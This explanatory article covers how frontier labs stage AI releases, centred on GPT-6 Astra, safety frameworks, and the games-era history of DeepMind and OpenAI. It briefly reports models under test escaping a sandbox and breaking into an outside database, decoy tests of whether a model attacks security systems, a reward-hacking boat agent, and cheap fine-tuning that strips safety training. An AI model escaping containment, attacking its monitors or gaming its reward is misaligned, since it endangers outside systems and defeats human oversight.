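# How frontier AI labs decide on release: closed testing and open deployment

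## What counts as releasing an AI model

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, computers run the model on vast amounts of data and keep adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. A few companies, called frontier labs, train models at or near the highest capability of their time, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For each new model, a lab has to decide who outside the company may use it, how soon, and on what terms.

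"Releasing" an AI model means making it usable by people outside the company that built it. Labs often say "deployment" instead, a broader term that also covers use by the company's own staff. Access widens over weeks or months, although news stories give a release a single date. As access widens, the lab's control over the model decreases, though not evenly.

### The path of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example because OpenAI published so much about the weeks before its release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

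During research, only the company's own researchers and automated systems use the model. A model in training writes and runs code, and some of its exercises include tools that could reach a network. OpenAI therefore runs this work in sandboxes, isolated computer environments meant to keep a model's actions away from real systems, and monitors what happens inside them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that check the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything suspicious to heavier automated investigators. Those can page staff, who are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing it covers. At this stage the developer can record everything the model does and withdraw it completely by stopping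 the run. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused one form of training on its newest models for two weeks.

Next the company's staff begin to use the model in their own work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on tests and risks that accompanied the release, staff could not use Astra until it passed "blocking" alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. After a restricted first period, staff at large got Astra as a coding agent, a program that carries out whole programming tasks by itself. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), OpenAI's employees can at this point give a model access to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure.

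A model can harm the public before the public can use it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A lab can at least withdraw access from its own staff easily. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended internal access to a model it had trained for long-running tasks, after limited use revealed kinds of failure that its tests had missed.

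The company's own tests overlap with all this. They are controlled evaluations, in which the tester sets the inputs, the tools and the consequences. For Astra the most important ones concerned hacking, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the results. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. While working on these, Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. Another test used decoy targets to see whether the model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Astra never went for the decoys, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards.

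Outside testers get access around the same time. In August, OpenAI promised in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test Astra. OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan, a firm that builds automated attacks on AI systems, to measure how well the model resisted them. The developer knows who these few users are and can end their access, but they will still know what they found.

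Trusted access is the first step that looks like a release. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access to Astra on 3 September through a programme called Daybreak Access. OpenAI restricted the model's most advanced hacking abilities further. A small group of testers had them first, and a second programme, Daybreak Blue, was to extend them to people who defend computer systems. Different customers could therefore have the same model with different abilities.

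Paying members of the public got access next. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's plan to offer the model "over the coming days" to subscribers of ChatGPT, its consumer app, and through its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model that stays on OpenAI's servers. Willison gave the price as $10 per million tokens (word fragments) sent in and $50 per million sent back.

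From this point, strangers use the model for tasks OpenAI did not choose. OpenAI can still see and control much of that use, because the model runs only on servers run by OpenAI or a cloud partner. Automated monitors check Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools. If a monitor flags a step, a ChatGPT user may have to review it before the task continues, while a task sent through the API stops. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The company also makes the model refuse more requests from accounts that look risky. It can close an account, change the safeguards overnight or withdraw the model.

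A lab can go further than OpenAI did with Astra by publishing a model's weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model.

### The gradient of release and structured access

Much of the vocabulary for these steps comes from two papers of the early 2020s. Irene Solaiman, then at Hugging Face, objected to the habit of sorting models into open and closed. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels:

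1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists.
2. Gradual or staged: access widens over a period that the developer spends studying harms, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019.
3. Hosted: users type into a web page or chat window and get an answer.
4. Cloud-based or API: software can query the model too, and customers can sometimes adapt it without holding a copy.
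5. Downloadable: the weights are public, but other components, such as the training data, may not be.
6. Fully open: weights, data, code and documentation are all public.

Systems further down the list are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but their risks are harder to control. Solaiman treats gating as a separate choice, since a developer can limit either a hosted or a downloadable model to approved users. She also notes that gating is easy to get around, because people share passwords and screens and can pass on the file of a downloadable model.

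Solaiman based the gradient on systems from 2018 to 2022, and Astra does not fit it neatly. "Fully closed" has to cover training, company tests and everyday use by staff, though by 2026 what a model could access differed enormously among them. Staged release describes the timing of access rather than the amount, so a lab can combine it with any level below it, as OpenAI did with Astra. The gradient also gives a system one position at a time, but vetted defenders and ordinary subscribers had access to different Astra capabilities.

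Structured access fits that last feature better. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, coined the term for an arrangement in which people use a system at arm's length, through an interaction the developer has designed to prevent harm. It needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what. Some are built into the software, like Astra's trained refusals, and others are procedural, like the vetting for Daybreak. In Shevlane's example, a developer that does not want a language model to give medical diagnoses could either remove medicine from the training data or turn away customers who want the model for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting round the use controls by retraining the model or building their own copy. His early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered from 2020 only to approved users through an API, partly for commercial reasons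 and partly because it feared mass-produced disinformation.

A developer can share a model as information or as a tool. An API shares it as a tool, letting people use certain abilities without giving them the model itself.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Shevlane's distinction also explains why open weights are fundamentally different from every earlier step. A developer can stop sharing a tool but cannot take back information, which recipients can pass on. He also argues that a developer cannot share just enough information for the good uses and no more. When Microsoft researchers published a chatbot named DialoGPT, they left out the last piece of code needed to produce text because they feared offensive outputs. Users then either could not run the model or found a substitute for the missing code online and could use the full model.

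*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and outside evaluations found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way because it published the model's weights, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could remove its own copy from the internet, but the other copies would still work.

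A developer that releases a model's weights cannot recall them, and it also loses control of the model's safeguards. Many of the safeguards on a hosted model are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a user with the weights can run the model without them. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can undo the safeguards inside the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta for less than $200 of computing. Toh and Jain conclude that a developer's tests before publication cover only the version it published, not the altered copies that people make and share.

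Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo everything, because people keep what they made with it, such as a working attack on a piece of software. A lab's weights can also become public without its choosing. In 2022 Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion, intending to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. Open weights let outsiders study and adapt a model without asking permission, but whether such benefits justify a step that no one can undo is a separate debate.

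### How a safety framework works

Most frontier labs now tie release decisions to a safety framework, a published set of rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with one. A company typically describes how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as by helping a novice build a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which this becomes realistic, and tests its models against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the framework requires stronger protections. Nine of the twelve companies commit to withholding a release if these are not ready, and eight have conditions for halting development. California now requires large developers to publish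 such a framework and comply with it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. It addresses only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a general instruction.

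The High level mainly restricts release. OpenAI may build a High model under security controls, but may not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The Critical level also restricts development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. For example, a model that can break into well-defended systems by itself is dangerous while it is still in the lab.

Astra was the first model to which OpenAI applied the upper threshold. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached it. For Critical cybersecurity capability, the framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI instead paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security rules, continued the work that met them, and delayed a large training run for future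 versions until 28 August. It then judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI makes this judgement internally. A Safety Advisory Group of staff makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI had said on 18 August that it would revise the framework.

### The main labs in December 2026

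Toh and Jain place OpenAI and Anthropic among the firms that favour closed models, and Meta among those that favour open weights. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) describes Meta's Llama licence as fairly permissive, with some limits on commercial use, and the terms of the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 as close to open source. The last column shows whether METR's December 2025 count included the lab.

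| Lab | Usual form of release | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hosted: ChatGPT and a paid API; open weights for gpt-oss-120b | Yes |
| Anthropic | Hosted: Claude apps and a paid API | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Hosted: Gemini app and a paid API | Yes |
| xAI | Hosted: Grok app and a paid API | Yes |
| Meta | Open weights for the Llama models | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Open weights | No |
| Alibaba | Open weights for the Qwen3 models | No |

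These habits partly reflect different views of what testing can establish. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI amended the system card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Solaiman had similarly argued that some harm to society may be undetectable before deployment, but that waiting for long-term evidence is too risky with a powerful system. This leaves open how much a lab must know about a system before outsiders use it, and whether the lab can learn that without them.

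## Games, simulators and scientific contests: where the labs began

For much of the 2010s, the leading labs could learn nearly everything they wanted to know about their systems without outside users, because the systems played games. DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014, made its name with programs for Atari, Go and StarCraft before it turned to proteins. OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015 and also spent much of its first years on games and robots. Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI's work on language models, had no such period. That work developed under quite different conditions.

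### Reinforcement learning and what it needs

Both labs relied on reinforcement learning, which trains a program by letting it act and rewarding it for what works. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes DeepMind's version for Atari video games. At each step, the program, or agent, receives the screen as raw pixels and picks a legal joystick action. An emulator, software that imitates the old console, carries out the action and returns the next screen and a reward equal to the change in score. Nobody tells the agent which moves were good, and a point may arrive thousands of steps after the move that earned it.

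DeepMind dealt with the delay by having the agent estimate the value of every available action. Write Q(s, a) for the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on, with distant rewards counting a little less than near ones. If the agent knew the values for the next situation, s′, it could work out the value for this one:

Q(s, a) = the average of r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all next actions a′)

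Here r is the immediate reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The agent starts with random guesses. After each move, it shifts its guess for Q(s, a) toward the right-hand side, which draws on slightly more information because it includes one real reward. Over millions of moves, the guesses for earlier moves come to reflect the points they lead to. There are far too many possible Atari screens to list in a table, so DeepMind used a neural network to estimate the values from the pixels and called it a deep Q-network, or DQN.

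Games suit this kind of research because the score shows how well the agent did, the emulator can run day and night at almost no cost, and the researcher can reset the game after a loss. The agent can also try random moves without harming bystanders, which a car or a medical system could not do with real people. DQN acted entirely at random when training began, because an agent that only repeats the move it rates highest never discovers a better one. DeepMind reduced the share of random moves to one in ten over the first million frames.

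But resets have a drawback. Mnih and colleagues mention an earlier Atari system that trained repeatedly on identical sequences and learned to exploit design flaws in several of the games, so its scores reflected those flaws as much as its skill.

### DQN on Atari

The 2013 paper covered seven games. DQN beat every previous method on six of them and a human expert on three. DeepMind's better-known paper, published in *Nature* in February 2015, extended the test to 49 games. DeepMind used the same network design and settings for every game but trained a new network on each, with about 38 days of play, so a network trained on Pong could not play Breakout. On 29 games, DQN scored more than 75 per cent of what a professional games tester scored after about two hours of practice on each game. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb, jump and dodge for some time before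 earning any points.

DeepMind released DQN's source code for non-commercial use alongside the *Nature* paper, and other groups rebuilt the system. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) describes one such reconstruction, which replicated DeepMind's results. It also describes how much the network's performance fluctuates during training. There was no need to consider how outsiders might misuse DQN, because it could only play Atari games.

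### AlphaGo, in private and then in public

Go was a much harder target. The board allows about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, and Plaat's reinforcement learning textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that Go programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) explains how AlphaGo got past that level. It first learned from the games of human experts which moves were plausible, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself and reinforced the strategies that won. During a match it searched ahead only along the most promising moves.

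DeepMind tested AlphaGo in private first. In October 2015 it invited the European champion, Fan Hui, to its London office, where AlphaGo won all five formal games and three of five faster, informal ones. DeepMind kept the result secret until late January 2016, when *Nature* published the paper. By then it had arranged a public match with Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

That match took place in Seoul in March 2016, and AlphaGo won 4–1. According to Hassabis, more than 200 million people watched. In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a mistake to professional commentators but proved decisive about a hundred moves later. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo misjudged badly, and the program's play deteriorated. Neither the games against Fan Hui nor its enormous number of games against itself had removed that weakness. Finding it took an exceptional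 opponent who was trying to win, and the only harm was one lost game.

Around the following new year, a stronger version played 60 fast games online against top professionals under assumed names and won them all before DeepMind revealed what it was. In May 2017 it beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, and DeepMind retired it. DeepMind never released the program, but it did publish papers and game records. Human players still study the games for ideas, and other groups, including one at Facebook, used the papers to build and publish strong Go programs of their own. DeepMind moved on to AlphaZero, which taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from only the rules.

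### AlphaStar among unsuspecting opponents

DeepMind brought its work closer to the public with AlphaStar, a program that played StarCraft II, a war game in which players command armies in real time and cannot see most of the map. In December 2018, AlphaStar won ten private games against two professionals. DeepMind broadcast the games the next month, and one of the professionals, Grzegorz Komincz, won a live game during the broadcast against a version that had to move its view around the map as humans do. Some players complained that AlphaStar had won the earlier games partly through inhumanly quick and precise clicking. DeepMind then tightened the limits on how often it could act.

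The final test took place on the game's public server. In July 2019 the publisher, Blizzard, announced that AlphaStar would join the ranked matches in Europe. Players had to opt in to face it, and the result counted towards their rating. They weren't told which opponent was AlphaStar, because DeepMind wanted them to play normally instead of hunting for tricks that work only on a computer. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each of the game's three races and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. *Nature* published the results in October 2019. DeepMind released recordings of the games and an outline of the algorithm, but not a version of AlphaStar that people could play against.

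This was a limited form of open deployment. DeepMind did not choose the opponents and could not control how they played. But everyone involved had agreed to take part, the rules of StarCraft restricted what could happen, and the experiment ended when DeepMind had its answer.

### AlphaFold and the blind contest

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, Hassabis gives three conditions that a scientific problem should meet before DeepMind takes it on, all of which Go meets. The problem should amount to a search through a vast number of combinations. There should be enough data to learn the shape of that space, or a simulator that can produce more. And there should be a clear objective to maximise or minimise.

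Predicting the shape of a protein suits a learning system well. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does. An average protein could in principle take some 10³⁰⁰ shapes. Over several decades, biologists had used expensive equipment to work out about 150,000 structures, which Hassabis calls "just about enough data" for the system to learn from.

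The field also had an unusually good test. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) contest have collected proteins whose structures laboratories have measured, or are about to, but have not yet published. Competing teams receive only the amino-acid sequences. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures without knowing which team made which prediction. Nobody can train on the unpublished structures, and DeepMind could not choose the proteins on which it was tested.

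DeepMind's first AlphaFold came first in CASP, a protein-structure prediction contest, at the end of 2018. In November 2020 the redesigned AlphaFold 2 achieved a median accuracy of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement. These results are weaker evidence of how well it handles problems outside the contest's scope. Hassabis concedes that AlphaFold 2 gave a static picture of a protein, whereas proteins in a cell move and interact.

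In July 2021, almost eight months after the contest, DeepMind published the method, the code and the trained network. A week later it opened a free database, built with the European Bioinformatics Institute, of about 350,000 predicted structures. A year after that it expanded the database to about 200 million, covering nearly every known protein. Hassabis says more than three million researchers have used it. DeepMind has said that it consulted over 30 experts in biology, security and ethics before the release, which it had no reason to do for a Go program.

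DeepMind restricted access to AlphaFold 3 more than it had for the previous version. The new model, published in May 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. At first DeepMind offered only a web page with a daily limit on predictions, and no code. Scientists objected that they could not check or build on the work, and in November 2024 DeepMind released the code and made the weights available to academics on request. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that uses AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs, so commercial interest is at least as likely as caution to explain the tighter restrictions.

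### OpenAI's games and robots

While DeepMind published results, OpenAI began by publishing games and simulated tasks for testing AI methods. Its first widely used product was Gym, a free software library released in April 2016 with a large collection of these tasks. They all had the same controls. A researcher's program sends an action and gets back an observation, a reward and a signal when the episode is over, and a single command resets the task. Researchers anywhere could therefore compare their methods on the same tasks.

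That December, OpenAI released Universe to extend this approach to ordinary software. An agent saw a screen's pixels and used a virtual keyboard and mouse in more than a thousand environments, from browser games to web forms. But the programs ran in real time, so researchers could no longer speed them up, and many had no clear score. OpenAI soon dropped Universe. Years later, labs returned to the idea as "computer use", one of the skills on which they now compare their models.

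One lasting lesson from Universe was that an agent can do well on a clearly defined score without doing what its designers want. In December 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then both at OpenAI, described an agent they had trained on a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

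OpenAI's largest game project was OpenAI Five, a system that played Dota 2, an online game between two teams of five. It trained for ten months, playing the equivalent of 45,000 years of games against itself. It lost two matches against professionals at the game's world championship in August 2018, then beat the reigning champions, a team called OG, 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI had simplified the game by allowing only 17 of its more than 100 characters. Days after the match, OpenAI let anyone play against the system over a long weekend. OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games and lost several dozen.

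DeepMind offered no equivalent public access to AlphaGo or AlphaStar, but the difference is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI opened its system for only a few days and for one purpose, after it had beaten the champions.

In 2018 OpenAI taught a human-like robot hand to turn a block to a requested position, and in 2019 to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, with all the training in simulation. A simulator never matches the real world exactly, so OpenAI varied the simulated cube's size and weight, the friction of the fingers and the look of the room, hoping the network would handle the real hand as one more variation. The real hand completed the cube in 60 per cent of attempts when the scramble took 15 turns to undo and in 20 per cent when it took 26. A conventional algorithm worked out the turns, and the network only had to carry them out without dropping the cube. OpenAI later disbanded the robotics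 team, citing a shortage of data.

### The turn to language models

Text had no such shortage. In June 2018 OpenAI researchers led by Alec Radford trained a network, later known as GPT-1, to predict the next word across thousands of unpublished books. The training still had a clear score because the books contained the right answers, so no one had to label anything or build a simulator. With a little further training on each task, the network set new records on nine of twelve language tests, though most of its training had not been on any of them. GPT-2, ten times larger, followed in February 2019. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements showing that prediction error fell smoothly and predictably as the network, the data and the computing power grew. This gave OpenAI a reason to spend heavily on larger networks, and GPT-3, with 175 billion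 parameters, came out that year.

A model that predicts text well may still not help someone who types a question, and no emulator returns a score for a helpful answer. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published one solution. They showed a person two short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better, then trained a second network to predict those judgements and used its predictions as the reward in place of a game score. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and it became the standard way to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Because the reward now depended on what a few raters liked, a model could learn to please them in ways the developer did not intend.

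Anthropic's founders came from this work, leaving OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021 to start the company. Dario Amodei had run OpenAI's research, Tom Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Kaplan and McCandlish had led the measurements of how model size affects performance. Clark, who had written about the burning boat with Amodei, had worked on policy, including the decision to release GPT-2 in stages. Anthropic therefore began with systems that the public would talk to, rather than with games or scientific contests. DeepMind was also building language models by then but did not open its early chatbots to the public. It is hard to tell whether these different beginnings caused the labs' later release habits, because commercial pressure and ownership changed over the same years.

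### What the closed settings leave out

A lab that works on games gets used to finishing projects. Once AlphaGo's match was over, DeepMind could write the paper and retire the program. DeepMind's *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019), Hassabis's year-end review of the company, puts the CASP protein contest, a paper in *Science* and a *Nature* cover first among the year's achievements, though it also lists work on Google's wind farms and app store. By these standards, a system is ready when it has won under rules that someone else can check. CASP and the anonymous StarCraft matches are still better designed than many tests that labs now run on language models, since outsiders supplied the problems or the opponents. These systems also could not infer that they might be in a test, as today's models often do.

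But the rules also keep out most of what makes a chatbot hard to assess. A Go opponent never asks for help with a difficult letter, where two reasonable people would disagree about whether the answer was good. There is also little room for misuse, since a hostile Dota player could beat OpenAI Five but couldn't use it to defraud someone else. The number of users matters less, too. Thousands of people played against OpenAI Five, but always under the same rules, while people use chatbots for purposes the developer never considered. A fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations will probably not show up in a test of 1,000, but it will turn up every day in a product with millions of users.

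### ARC-AGI-3

Researchers have since tried to build games that come closer to open-ended problems. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs tests of general reasoning, introduced a set of small puzzle games with no instructions or stated aim. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a few possible actions, and must work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning. The designers used no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge from the internet should not help. They kept most of the games private and included only those that at least two of ten ordinary people could finish without having seen them before.

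The scoring rewards quick learning. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the model took, and squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the model takes 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent, and xAI's Grok-4.20 scored 0.1 per cent.

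The scores then rose very fast, and they depended heavily on the software around the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in the official set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. The same model scored 38.3 per cent with two general settings of OpenAI's service, one that preserved the reasoning and one that summarised older material. The foundation's co-founder François Chollet accepted such settings as long as they were available to every customer and not made for the test.

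By September the foundation was reporting scores from two set-ups. In the standard one, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted one, the developer's own software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in the adapted one. OpenAI quoted the higher figure in its launch announcement. In the adapted set-up at its highest setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human on 96 per cent of the levels. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent in the standard set-up and became the first model to score 100 per cent in the adapted one. Eight months earlier, every model had scored below 1 per cent.

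The standard score is useful for comparing models under equal conditions, while the adapted score is closer to what a paying customer would get. A lab deciding on a release needs the adapted score, because customers use the model with its software, memory and tools. A low score can also go out of date quickly. A lab that had judged GPT-5.6 Sol by the official set-up alone would have underestimated it almost fivefold.

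Even so, a perfect score doesn't establish how a model will behave outside the games. ARC Prize points out that its games are closed-ended and deterministic and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. When a player guesses the aim correctly, the level ends, which confirms the guess. People who use a model for their own work often can't say exactly what they want until they see a wrong answer, and sometimes not even then. Zvi Mowshowitz's round-up of early reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes mathematicians delighted with its proofs and many other users who liked it much less. He complains that the model solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted it to do. These are impressions from the first days after the release, but his complaint concerns the skill that the games were supposed to test.

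## The case for keeping systems in the lab until they are understood

Demis Hassabis would have liked to develop general-purpose AI the way DeepMind developed its protein models. In his view, researchers should study a powerful new system under controlled conditions until they understand it, while the public benefits from specialised tools such as AlphaFold. But Google DeepMind released one general model after another to the public while he ran it, from 2023 until August 2026.

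TIME's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (2023) carried an early version of the argument. Hassabis said he would advocate "not moving fast and breaking things", a reference to Facebook's old motto, which encouraged engineers to release first and make repairs later. Facebook reached three billion users that way and was unprepared when disinformation and incitement to genocide appeared on its platform. Hassabis compared some AI developers to experimentalists who don't realise they are holding dangerous material, with the public as their guinea pigs. He was urging caution before Google fell behind in chatbots. Perrigo, who conducted the interview, dates it to November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, 2025).

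In August 2025 Hassabis told the *Guardian* that, if it had been up to him, AI would have stayed in the lab longer and DeepMind would have done more work like AlphaFold and "maybe cured cancer". The journalist Cleo Abram asked him about that remark in April 2026, and his reply, transcribed on the website Versolexis, is the fullest account of what he had wanted.

### The argument in steps

Hassabis starts from the view that AI will be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and could transform society ten times faster, as Crouse (2025) reported from his *Guardian* interview in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*. He is thinking mainly of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

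Demis Hassabis thinks a technology on the scale of AI calls for the methods of a laboratory science. A researcher forms a hypothesis about what a system will do and designs an experiment that could prove it wrong. In a controlled setting, the researcher can change one thing at a time and repeat the test. That is very hard to do with a product that millions of people use in different ways while its developer keeps changing it. Hassabis told Axios in March 2023 that developers should understand their systems in this way before releasing them. Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) also quotes him on adding protections "beforehand rather than just fixing them after the fact".

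Hassabis's argument for waiting rests on uncertainty about the risk, not on a prediction of disaster. In April 2025 Perrigo asked him whether AI systems would tend to deceive people and seek power. Hassabis answered that very able researchers disagree about this, which suggested to him that nobody knows enough to quantify the risk. Control might prove easier than the pessimists expect, but he wants researchers to find out ahead of time, because a later correction could come too late.

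A general system might help to cure diseases, in which case people would die during each year of delay who could have been saved. Hassabis's answer is for labs to use the general algorithms they develop on the way to AGI to build many narrow systems like AlphaFold, each of which does one job. People would get new medicines, materials and energy sources while work on AGI continued slowly. These systems would also avoid much of the risk of a public chatbot, since a protein model, for example, cannot write fraudulent emails.

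Narrow systems can still be dangerous. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had reversed the goal of a drug-design model that normally avoids toxic molecules. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that might be lethal, including the nerve agent VX. Narrow systems also take time to produce benefits. Hassabis told Abram that a drug takes about ten years to develop on average and that only about 10 per cent get through clinical trials. Nearly five years after DeepMind published AlphaFold 2, he said some drugs in trials had drawn on it and hoped for dozens within a few years.

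Checking a system takes time, and a lab that stops to check while its rivals release products may lose customers and staff to them. Hassabis described the labs as locked into a ferocious commercial race, as well as a rivalry between the United States and China. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that he worries about a "race to the bottom" among labs and wants regulation that can keep pace with them.

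DeepMind felt competitive pressure to publish even before ChatGPT. In 2022 its researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that labs had been training language models inefficiently. With the same amount of computation, a smaller model trained on more text would do better. According to TIME, the company's ethics board discussed whether publishing the result would help less scrupulous firms build more powerful systems. DeepMind published it anyway, partly because, Hassabis said, "we weren't the only people to know". Any lab that expects its rivals to make the same discovery has the same reason to publish or release.

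### A CERN for AI

Hassabis told Abram that in his ideal world the best scientists would have worked together on AGI in a "CERN-like effort". CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 and still fund together. Physicists from many countries share its accelerators and publish their findings. An AI project on this model would build the most advanced systems in one place, and its researchers would understand each step before taking the next. Without rivals, no participant would gain by skipping a check. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis wanted to keep AI in the lab longer* quotes him as saying that this might take a decade or even two longer, a delay he thinks the stakes would justify.

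At a London event that month, he also argued that the makers of AI should not all come from "20 square miles of the U.S." (Ahmed 2026, *Forget the chatbot wars*).

Hassabis says he held this ideal for years, but he has not explained how to achieve it. CERN's member states pool their money because none of them wants to pay for the largest accelerators alone, and nobody earns much from discovering a particle. Several companies can pay for a frontier AI model, and each expects to make a great deal of money from it. A CERN for AI would therefore slow the race only if governments also stopped everyone outside it from building similar systems, a restriction CERN has never needed.

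In October 2026, Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reported that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, far less than the extra time his careful path would need. He also has not explained how researchers would know that they understood a general system well enough to move on. Protein structure predictions were scored in a blind contest, and without some equivalent for general systems, a lab could declare a system understood at any point or never do so.

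### LaMDA and Sparrow

Before 2023, Google and DeepMind came fairly close to keeping general systems in the lab. They were separate organisations under Google's parent company, Alphabet, and each had a chatbot that it did not open to the public.

In May 2021 Google announced LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), which could hold a conversation on almost any subject. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that he believed LaMDA was sentient. Google rejected the claim and later fired him. LaMDA became famous, though almost nobody outside the company had used it. In August 2022 Google began letting people who signed up use an app called AI Test Kitchen, which offered only a few narrow demonstrations, including one in which LaMDA was meant to keep the conversation on dogs.

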